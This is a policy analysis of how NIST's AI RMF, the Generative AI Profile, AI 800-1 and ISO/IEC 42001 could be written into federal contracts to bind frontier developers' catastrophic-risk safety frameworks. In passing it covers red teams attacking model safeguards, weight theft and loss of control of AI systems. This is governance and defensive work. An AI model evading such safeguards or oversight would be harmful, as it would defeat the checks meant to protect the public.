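# NIST AI RMF, NIST AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for federal contractors' AI safety frameworks

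## How a contract makes a standard binding, and what a safety framework has to settle

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 are three documents on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards and measurement agency, wrote the AI RMF and AI 800-1. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001. None of the three is binding on its own, but when a federal agency writes one into a contract, the supplier must do what the document requires and can be sued if it lies about having done so.

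This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agency that buys from one of them may want some assurance about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through biological, chemical or cyber misuse of a model or through loss of control of an AI system. The agency could specify what the developer's safety policy must contain, but it is much less work to require an "adequate" policy and define "adequate" by naming an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001 could save further work, because outside auditors issue certificates against it and a contracting officer could accept the certificate without reading the policy. Whether either shortcut provides the assurance the agency wants depends on what the documents contain and how the clause cites them.

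### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a written policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger action, and what it then does. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more agreed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve policies that existed by December 2025, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

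The developer first names a severe risk, such as biological weapons, and describes a plausible way a model could lead to it. From that description it derives a capability threshold, the level of model ability that requires stated safeguards or a halt. It then runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Others prevent users of the released product from reaching the dangerous ability. If the safeguards aren't ready when the model crosses the threshold, decision rules require the developer to hold back the release or stop development. Governance covers who in the company decides, who oversees them, and how the policy changes.

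METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each part:

| Part | What METR looked for | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability levels that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Evaluations | A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Evaluations | Testing that draws out the model's full ability | 7 |
| Safeguards | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards | Limits on the deployed model | 12 |
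| Decision rules | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Decision rules | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Governance | Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 |
| Governance | A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

A clause that requires only "a frontier safety framework" therefore requires less than it seems to. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had policies without capability thresholds. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious but much less severe than a pandemic. And since all twelve policies provide for their own revision, a developer bound only to whichever policy it has in force could loosen its obligation by publishing a new version. It could not loosen an outside standard this way, which is a large part of such a standard's appeal.

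### Three kinds of document

The AI RMF is voluntary. It describes results for an organisation to reach, such as knowing its AI risks and having ways to respond to them, and lets the organisation choose its methods and decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of technical guidelines for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It recommends practices for keeping people from misusing those models. Its subject is much closer to that of a frontier safety framework, but its recommendations are not binding.

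ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, assesses risk and corrects itself, but not how safe its product must be. Unlike the two NIST documents, it contains requirements in the strict sense. An auditor can check these, so a third party can certify in writing that an organisation meets the standard within a stated scope.

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and 21 colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frontier safety frameworks with international standards and left ISO/IEC 42001 largely aside. They explain that management-system standards govern how an organisation runs its processes overall, and that risk management is only one component of that. This was a decision about scope, not a judgement of ISO/IEC 42001's quality. For the closest match, they worked mainly with ISO 31000, the general risk-management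 standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

### From a reference to an obligation

Incorporation by reference means making an outside document binding by naming it in a contract or rule without reprinting it. Federal contracting officers do this constantly, and many standard clauses appear in a contract only as a number and a title. Defence contractors already live with one NIST document on these terms, SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive information. But the technique is easy to do badly. Suppose an agency writes:

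> The contractor shall maintain a safety framework informed by the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

A developer could sign that and change nothing.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears appeals in federal contract disputes. In *Northrop Grumman v. United States* (2008), it required clear language showing that the parties meant to make an outside document part of their contract, not just to acknowledge that it was relevant. "Shall comply with" is a safe choice, but "informed by", "aligned with" and "consistent with" leave room for dispute over whether the standard is binding.

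The clause also doesn't specify an edition. NIST revises its publications, and ISO reviews its standards every five years, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Without a date or version number, the parties can dispute whether the contractor must follow the text as it stood at signature or the current text. Fixing the edition gives certainty, but the text goes out of date quickly in this field. Requiring the latest edition keeps the duty current, but it lets NIST or ISO change the contract's requirements even though neither is a party to it, and the contractor will want to be paid for any extra work.

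Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and citing a document in a contract does not turn its recommendations into requirements. The government's own purchasing rules also use "must" for what is mandatory and "should" for what is not. In the FAR Council's current rewrite of those rules, the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies "must" use certain standards where they exist, but "should" apply standards "initially for guidance only" and decide later how far to tailor them. If an agency wants recommendations to be binding, the contract clause has to make them binding, for instance by requiring the contractor to carry out each recommended practice and to read "should" as "shall". Even then, where a document recommends that a developer choose its own threshold, the developer only has to have a threshold and can set it at any level.

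Both sides need to be able to get the text, which is simple for NIST's documents and less so for ISO's.

Finally, a contractor that falls short is liable for breach of contract. One that knowingly misrepresents its compliance while asking for payment also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the misrepresentation has to be material to the decision to pay, and an agency that knew about the shortfall and paid anyway weakens its own case. In practice, the strength of the threat depends on the contract's wording, because it is very hard to prove that a company lied about being "informed by" a standard and much easier to prove that it lied about having run a named test on a named model.

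### Where the rules now sit

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing. It is being rewritten, so citations to it need checking. According to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026), agencies began using the new text in 2025 through temporary deviations, and formal rules are following in batches.

The relevant provision is the preference for voluntary consensus standards. A rule in the Federal Register (1999) placed it at FAR 11.101(c), and older guidance cites it there. The deviation text issued under the FAR overhaul numbers it 11.201, but the codified regulation keeps the old numbering until a final rule replaces it. The formal rule for Part 11 has not yet appeared. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not list Part 11 in the June 2026 batch. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports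 that the September batch, which also omits Part 11, brought the total to eight of twelve planned rules.

The FAR Council is also considering renumbering every clause, so that numbers now beginning with 52.2 would begin with 52.4, according to the law firm Wiley in Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*. Clauses already in contracts would generally stay in force until a modification removes them.

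For anyone drafting an AI safety clause, the substance of the FAR rewrite matters more than its numbering. Under the proposed rule on commercial purchases, an agency would generally need a deviation (formal permission to depart from the FAR) before adding a clause that the FAR does not prescribe for them, as the National Law Review explains. A chatbot subscription is almost certainly a commercial purchase. Clauses without a basis in statute or executive order would also face periodic public review of whether they should lapse. Under 11.102 of the overhauled text, agencies may include restrictive provisions only as far as their needs require or the law authorises, so an agency that wants a say over models it is not buying will have to explain why it needs one.

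### The preference for consensus standards

The rule at 11.201 is based on section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and on OMB Circular A-119, which implements it. If a voluntary consensus standard exists, an agency must use it instead of a "Government-unique" one, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. A voluntary consensus standard is one that a private body develops through an open process, with a balance of interests and a way to appeal.

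On a quick reading, this decides the question in ISO's favour. The *FAR Overhaul* text gives the ISO 9000 family of quality-management standards as an example of what it means, and ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard. The AI RMF and AI 800-1 come from a government agency.

The preference for consensus standards does not clearly favor ISO/IEC 42001 over NIST's documents, however. NIST's documents may not be "Government-unique", a label for standards that the government writes for its own use, because NIST wrote them for private companies to adopt voluntarily. More importantly, the preference applies only if a consensus standard exists for the agency's purpose. If the agency needs to know which test result should stop a release, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify one, then there is no consensus standard to prefer on that point.

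The Act and the Circular require an agency to give reasons when it passes over a consensus standard for a government-unique one. Under the Agriculture Department's *Subpart 411.1—Selecting and Developing Requirements Documents*, for example, the head of a contracting activity determines that the voluntary standard is unlawful or impracticable to use, and submits the determination to OMB through NIST. NIST could thus forward another agency's reasons for preferring a NIST document, but this is hardly an obstacle. These requirements have no bearing on whether ISO/IEC 42001 is adequate for catastrophic risk.

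### Paying to read the rules

The NIST documents are free to download. ISO and its national members sell ISO/IEC 42001, and the free preview stops before the requirements begin. A frontier developer can easily afford a copy, but legislators, journalists and outside researchers must also buy one to see what a contractor has promised. Because the standard is copyrighted, the agency cannot simply paste its text into a public contract.

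When a federal agency incorporates a document into a published rule, it needs the approval of the Director of the Federal Register, and the document must be reasonably available to the people the rule affects. Individual contracts go through no such check. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal texts, could post standards that governments had incorporated into law because its non-commercial posting was fair use. It is unclear whether that reasoning would cover a standard that binds only through a contract. An agency can avoid most of these access problems by stating the important duties in its own words and citing ISO for the rest, but it would then have to do much of the drafting that it hoped citing a standard would spare it.

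### "Super intelligence" and the renamed centre

A new executive order could also make contract clauses about AI ambiguous. President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. For now, the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and implies no higher level of ability. Agencies need not alter existing contracts or regulations. But the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which may differ from the existing one. A clause about "SI systems" should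 therefore state which definition it uses.

The AI RMF still appears under its old name on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the day after the order. NIST's centre for testing and standards for advanced AI, however, began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), NIST dropped the word "safety" in 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov reports that it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). All three names refer to the same office, so a clause that gives it a role should add "or its successor".

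### Five questions and an example contractor

Five questions bring out whether a document, once in a contract, does the work of a safety framework:

1. Which hazards must the developer assess?
2. What result is unacceptable?
3. What must then happen?
4. Who checks, and on what evidence?
5. Which edition binds?

They are easier to judge against an example. A developer, the example contractor, sells a chatbot to a civilian agency, and nobody objects to the chatbot. But in tests, the company's next, unreleased model appears to help non-experts towards a biological weapon. The agency is not buying that model and might never hear of it, yet that model is the reason for wanting a safety framework.

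OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version 2 that METR quotes, answers these questions for biological and chemical harm, one of the hazards OpenAI tracks. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it applies security controls while development continues. The example contractor's model probably qualifies as "High". Microsoft's framework would rate it "Critical" if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled actor, so the two companies grade the same finding differently.

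OpenAI's framework is much less firm about checking and about which edition applies. OpenAI itself judges whether safeguards are sufficient, based on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they are applied. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, and a board committee has an oversight role. The framework also refers to third-party evaluations and stress-testing, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but OpenAI still makes the decision and can revise the framework. An outside standard would improve the contract by adding an independent check and a fixed text, provided that the contract kept the named hazard, the threshold and the duty to hold back the model.

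## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the oldest and most general of the three documents. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed it in public, through three workshops and two drafts. It is about forty pages long and is meant for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI in any sector, from a bank that screens loan applications to a developer of frontier models. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A profile adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or type of risk.

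### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The framework's first part explains how to think about AI risk, and its second part, the Core, lists what an organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, a result such as an inventory of the organisation's AI systems or a way for users to report problems.

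| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

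Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to set it up first and then start on Map. After Map, they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. If they go ahead, they measure the mapped risks and manage what they find.

Much of Measure consists of checking a system for NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable (it works accurately and dependably), safe, secure and resilient (it withstands attacks and recovers from faults), accountable and transparent (people can find out how its developers built it and who answers for it), explainable and interpretable (people can understand how it works and what its output means), protective of privacy, and fair. NIST tells organisations to balance these characteristics according to context because they can conflict. For example, techniques that protect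 privacy can make a model less accurate.

Catastrophic risk falls mainly under "safe". A safe system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment, a definition NIST takes from an ISO/IEC document. NIST doesn't define those conditions, and it leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement.

### How much the subcategories leave to the organisation

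Map 1.5 reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. An auditor can check that the document exists, but Map 1.5 sets no limit on the risk an organisation may accept. A developer could fully meet Map 1.5 by documenting that it accepts a one-in-ten chance of helping a novice build a weapon.

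Measure 2.6 is tougher, because a system could fail it. It calls for the organisation to evaluate the system regularly for safety risks, and to demonstrate that the system it is about to deploy is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the developer sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5, and it only has to evaluate the risks that it identified under Map. If it never listed biological weapons as a risk, it does not have to evaluate the system for that risk. The demonstration also applies only to a system "to be deployed", so a model that stays inside the company can fall outside the requirement.

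Under Manage 2.4, an organisation needs working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This is useful, but the developer still decides what the intended use is and can replace the system with a newer version instead of shutting it down. Inconsistency with intended use is also a poor trigger for biological misuse. A model that helps a student fix a failed laboratory procedure is doing what its developer intended, and the same ability could help someone with a harmful purpose.

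An organisation need not adopt all 72 subcategories either. NIST writes that some organisations may select from among them, and that the actions in the Core are not a checklist. Even if an agency requires its contractor to "comply with" the AI RMF, instead of using the weaker "informed by", the contractor can pick twenty convenient subcategories and argue that it has used the framework as NIST intended. The agency can prevent this by listing the subcategories it wants, but that would not close the gap in Map 1.5.

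### Stopping for catastrophic risk

One passage in the framework's first part reads much like a frontier safety framework. NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

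This appears strict because it covers development as well as release, whereas a third of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed contain no conditions for halting development.

A page earlier, however, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". This greatly weakens the duty to stop when a risk is unacceptable, because the developer decides how much risk it will bear and therefore which risks are unacceptable. The developer also judges when it has managed the risk "sufficiently" and can start again.

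An agency's lawyer could reply that NIST lists catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable risk level, so a developer can't simply declare that it tolerates catastrophic risk. That is probably the better reading, but it helps the agency little because NIST gives no test for when a catastrophic risk is "present". The developer can answer that its model poses no such risk while it stays on the company's own servers, or that the model's refusals have reduced the risk below a catastrophic level.

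The passage is also easy to leave out of a contract by accident. It uses "should" and sits outside the Core, so a clause that requires the contractor to carry out the Core's functions, categories and subcategories doesn't include it. Under the nearest subcategory, Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed, and a decision to proceed satisfies it. Manage 1.3 lists acceptance among the possible responses to risks that the organisation considers a high priority.

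The AI RMF allows someone other than the developer to set the risk tolerance. It says organisations should follow existing regulations and guidelines on how much risk is acceptable, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own only where none exist. An agency could therefore write the tolerance into the contract, for instance by barring the release of any model that gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological weapon unless stated safeguards are working. Measure 2.6 would then have a defined limit to test against, and it would be clear when the duty to stop applied, but the agency would have written the hardest part of a safety framework itself. If it relied on the word "reasonable" instead, a court would have to decide how much risk a reasonable frontier developer accepts, even though developers grade the same test result differently.

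### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, comes much closer to addressing catastrophic risk. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the White House rescinded in January 2025. Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that NIST's framework still remains in place as voluntary guidance.

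The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", which means easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, information security, includes lower barriers to cyberattacks. The other ten concern confidently stated falsehoods, violent or hateful content, privacy, environmental impact, bias, unhealthy reliance on AI systems, the integrity of public information, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and untraceable components from suppliers.

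The profile's list of risks does not include loss of control of an AI system. NIST confined the profile to risks for which evidence existed in mid-2024 and left out "speculative risks" from "more advanced, future" systems. That rule is sensible for most organisations but suits frontier developers poorly, because a frontier safety framework is meant to settle what the company will do about a model it has not yet built.

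The profile's discussion of biological weapons also relies on evidence available at the time. NIST cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and infers that the best models of the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It adds that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment, that specialised biological design tools might help more than language models, and that ongoing monitoring would improve assessments of the risk. This assessment covers models available before July 2024, so a contractor should not be able to cite it as a finding about a model trained in 2026.

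A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* objected that NIST was too relaxed about CBRN hazards in the draft. The commenter argued that the RAND study NIST relied on applied only to models that developers serve from their own computers, where they can still block users. Developers lose that control if they publish the weights. The final text still relies on the finding of minimal help.

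One change from the draft widens the risk category. The draft called it "CBRN Information", the name discussed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's (2024) response to NIST. NIST then added "or Capabilities", which made it harder for a developer to argue that the category covers only retrieving dangerous facts and excludes help with designing something new.

### Could a contracting officer tell who had complied?

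The profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). NIST attaches each to a subcategory of the AI RMF and tags it with the risks it addresses. The actions mostly follow four topics that NIST's working group had taken up, so many have nothing to do with weapons. The topics are governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance, which means tracing where content came from.

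The ones with a CBRN tag include several that would belong in a frontier safety framework. The codes in brackets are NIST's own.

| Suggested action | What an officer could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Before developing highly capable models, set a test plan and response policy for CBRN and cyber misuse (GV-1.3-003) | Both documents exist and predate the model | Which tests, how often, and which models are "highly capable" |
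| Set minimum thresholds and review them before approving deployment (GV-1.3-002) | Thresholds exist and a review took place | Where the thresholds lie |
| Devise a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) | A plan exists | What is unacceptable, and whether anyone has to use the plan |
| Have policies for independent evaluations in proportion to the risk (GV-3.2-001) | A policy exists, perhaps with an evaluator's report | How thorough the evaluation is and what follows from a bad result |
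| Involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004) | Names and dates | When the duty begins and whether the advice has any effect |
| Protect staff who report serious, well-supported dangers to the public (GV-2.1-005) | Written protections exist | Whether staff can rely on them |

An officer could at least catch a contractor that had done nothing. It is easy to prove that a test plan is missing, and a contractor that falsely claimed to have one when requesting payment would risk serious liability under the False Claims Act. The requirement to write the plan before developing the model is especially useful because it stops a company from choosing its tests after seeing the results.

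The officer could not use NIST's guidance to tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose one developer recruits people without scientific training, measures how much further they get with the model than without it, and holds back the release if the difference is large. Another asks the model fifty quiz questions and treats anything short of a perfect score as safe. Both have a test plan, a threshold and a review. NIST gives the officer no grounds for rejecting the quiz, even though it provides almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

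A contractor could also argue that some of the actions don't apply to it, because NIST tells organisations to decide which ones are relevant based on their own considerations and uses. To make the actions binding, a contract clause would need to list them by code and take that decision away from the contractor.

### The case for a general framework

NIST set out to produce a catalogue of outcomes that applied to any AI technology, and it explicitly rejected "one-size-fits-all requirements", so it would be unfair to blame it for not writing a contract clause. A company that sells software for sorting job applications would have no use for a threshold for help with biological weapons, but a common vocabulary helps the company, its customers and its insurers talk about the same risks.

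The difficulty of measuring AI risk is another reason not to set a numerical tolerance for it. NIST noted in 2023 that there was no consensus on "robust and verifiable" ways to measure this risk, so a number would have given a false impression of precision. NIST also acknowledged that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable.

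NIST uses profiles to add detail to the framework. A profile can cover a particular sector or use, and a "Target Profile" sets out the outcomes an organisation wants to reach, which it can compare with its present practice. An agency could write its requirements as a Target Profile and attach it to a contract.

Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a financial-sector version of the AI RMF, announced in February 2026 by a partnership led by the Treasury Department with executives from over 100 financial institutions. This version keeps NIST's four functions but adds 230 controls, about three for each of NIST's subcategories, and examples of "effective evidence" that a firm has put a control in place. These additions make it much more useful to an auditor than the AI RMF alone.

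That is a good defence of NIST, but it doesn't help an agency that cites only the general framework. The financial version is detailed because people who knew the sector worked on it for a long time. Even so, many of the controls that Mondaq describes require a firm to have a process or a policy, and the version is still voluntary. NIST has published no equivalent for frontier developers, although researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written a profile for general-purpose AI.

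NIST's next profile probably won't fill the gap either. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will guide infrastructure operators on what to consider when they use AI. A power company could use it to question its suppliers, but it is not a guide to what an AI developer should do about a dangerous model.

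### A revision that is still pending

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" in a presentation to its outside advisory committee. In August, NIST's AI resource site still described the revision as in progress. No draft appears to be public as of early October 2026, and ExecutiveGov mentions none in its October survey of NIST's current AI projects.

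The order does not address catastrophic risk, so the revision may leave the passage on stopping development unchanged. It could still affect contracts that cite the framework. The obvious candidate for removal in the Core is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. But Govern 3 also contains subcategory 3.2, on who oversees AI systems, and NIST attached the profile's action on independent evaluations to that subcategory. If NIST deletes the whole category, the action will no longer be attached to any subcategory in the framework. If NIST then renumbers the categories that follow, a clause that cites "Govern 4.1" will refer to different text from what the parties intended.

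A clause that cites only "the AI RMF" is worse, because it doesn't specify whether the contractor must follow version 1.0 or the revision. NIST changes the first number for a major revision and the second for a minor one, which should help, but only if the clause includes a version number. The title could also change under the "super intelligence" order.

The short name "AI RMF" also leaves unclear which documents it covers. The profile is a separate publication, and none of the framework's 72 subcategories mentions biological weapons, so a contractor could reasonably argue that a promise to follow "the AI RMF" did not cover the profile's CBRN actions. NIST also publishes suggestions for applying the framework in an online Playbook, which it plans to update frequently. A careful drafter would cite "NIST AI 100-1 (January 2023) and NIST AI 600-1 (July 2024)" and say whether later versions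 apply.

### The example contractor under the AI RMF

Suppose the civilian agency's contract cites both documents by number and date, makes every subcategory and every CBRN action mandatory, and applies them to the whole company, including models the agency isn't buying. This is about as strong as a clause based on the AI RMF can be without adding its own requirements.

Under the framework alone, the example contractor could have drawn up its own list of risks and left out biological weapons. The profile names them, along with cyberattacks, so the contractor has to look for that hazard. Because it needed a test plan before it developed the new model, it can't excuse itself by saying that it never looked. It would still have no specific duty to assess loss of control.

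The tests now show that the model helps non-experts towards making a biological weapon. Whether that result is unacceptable depends on the risk tolerance and thresholds the contractor set. The model passes if the threshold was enabling a complete novice to produce a weapon without other help, and the model got the test subjects only most of the way there.

If the model fails, the contractor has a plan to halt development or deployment, and NIST's passage on catastrophic risk supports doing so. The contractor could instead add safeguards, conclude that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and continue. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the residual risks that acquirers of its systems and their end users face, but most people killed in a biological attack would be neither. The contractor also doesn't have to send this document to the agency.

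Contractors largely check their own compliance with the AI RMF. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a contractor can rely on its own staff. The profile adds a policy on independent evaluations but lets the contractor decide how deep they go, based on its view of the risk. Dhiman notes that nobody issues certificates of compliance with the framework. The evidence stays with the contractor unless the agency has negotiated a right to see it.

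The agency did at least specify the edition in the contract. If NIST publishes its revision next year, the contractor's duties won't change unless the agency negotiates a modification to adopt the new text. Until then, the contract also keeps the profile's 2024 account of what language models can do for someone planning a biological attack, which the contractor's own test results contradict.

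## NIST AI 800-1 on misuse of foundation models, and the NIST drafts that followed

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of AI 800-1, covers only the deliberate misuse of a model to harm public safety or national security. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

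These voluntary guidelines set seven objectives for developers and suggest 20 practices for meeting them. For each practice, they give recommendations for doing it well and list records that could show whether the developer did it. These lists are the most useful part for a contract, and the AI RMF's Core has nothing like them.

### From threat profiles to public reports

| Objective | Practices | Records an agency could ask for |
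|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Forecast the model's capabilities, write threat profiles, assess the risk of each | The threat profiles, the reasons for thinking the list adequate, a risk assessment for each |
| 2. Plan to manage it | Match capabilities to safeguards, make an organisational plan | Criteria for choosing safeguards, steps to take if they prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft, maintain sufficient security | Results of any break-in tests, a summary of security measures |
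| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test capabilities, have a red team attack the safeguards | Test tasks, results and methods; the red team's members, access, time and success |
| 5. Reduce risk before deployment | Add safeguards, assess the residual risk, choose how to deploy | The safeguards, evidence that they work, the basis for judging the risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse, respond to incidents, take reports, protect outside researchers, pay bounties | Summaries of monitoring and incident response, policies for researchers, bounty terms |
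| 7. Disclose practices | Publish transparency reports, share information, report incidents | The public report, a list of who received what, a description of incident reporting |

Before training a model, the developer studies "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities, to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles that set out who might misuse the model, which chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. Compliance is much easier to check here than with the AI RMF's general call to identify risks, because an officer can see whether the profiles predate the model and cover an obvious threat.

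Under Objective 2, the developer decides which safeguards each dangerous capability would need and records "concrete steps" to take if later tests show that the safeguards are inadequate. These steps are the closest thing in AI 800-1 to a decision rule, but the developer chooses them.

The security objective is stricter. NIST recommends that a company develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and that it adjust or halt development if it learns the risk has grown. NIST also recommends safeguards against malicious employees, such as limiting who can access the weights or requiring two people to act together. However, the objective calls for halting only when security is weak, so a developer with good security can keep training a dangerous model.

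AI 800-1 improves most on the AI RMF in its guidance on testing. It gives an officer grounds to reject the fifty-question quiz on which anything short of a perfect score counted as safe, which the AI RMF did not. NIST treats cheap tests as a way to rule out danger. If a model fails questions that are much easier than making a weapon, it probably can't help much with the weapon. If the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, as a score of 49 out of 50 would, the developer should move on to more expensive and precise tests.

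Developers should also get the best performance they can from the model, by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, and allow for attackers who would try even harder. The listed records describe each test in enough detail to reproduce it. An agency without its own biologists could pass the records to CAISI or an outside laboratory.

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. NIST recommends choosing red team members for their ability to succeed, considering their expertise and independence from the developer, and comparing their time and resources with a real attacker's. A reader could tell from the records if a red team consisted of only two employees working for one afternoon.

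Objective 5 is weaker because it lets the developer decide whether to modify the deployment, delay it or do neither if the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough. NIST suggests a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after a release, and a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. But in the last record under this objective, the developer explains why the risk was within "the organization's risk tolerances", so the developer again sets the limit.

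After release, the developer monitors for misuse and publishes the methods and results of its evaluations as far as is safe. None of the 20 practices requires it to report those results to the government, although NIST mentions sharing sensitive details only with national security authorities. If an agency wants the records, its contract has to give it the right to receive them.

The wording of AI 800-1 would weaken a clause that merely made it mandatory. Many recommendations begin with "Consider", and a duty to consider something is easy to meet. NIST also lets organisations reach the objectives in whatever way they find appropriate, including through their own practices. It suggests that a developer using an alternative keep similar records and explain why the alternative works at least as well. An agency should require that explanation for each alternative a contractor uses.

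### Counting only the risk a model adds

AI 800-1 applies to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces. If criminals can already do something with a search engine, ordinary hacking software or an older model, only the extra help they get from the new model counts as marginal risk.

NIST gives an example from cybercrime. Suppose a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the same criminals can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If these attacks cost their victims $400 million a year (an invented figure), the cost rises to $500 million, and the model's marginal risk is $100 million a year. The real increase could be smaller if additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if quicker attacks attract more criminals.

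For rare disasters, the suggested method is to multiply the impact by the increase in likelihood. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, its marginal risk would be 200 expected deaths a year. Nobody knows such probabilities anywhere near this precisely, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions the developer chooses.

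It is sensible to judge a model by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, because withholding one that adds nothing deprives honest users of it without protecting anyone. The test also focuses attention on the people a model would help most. A trained scientist in a professional laboratory might succeed without help, whereas a novice probably wouldn't.

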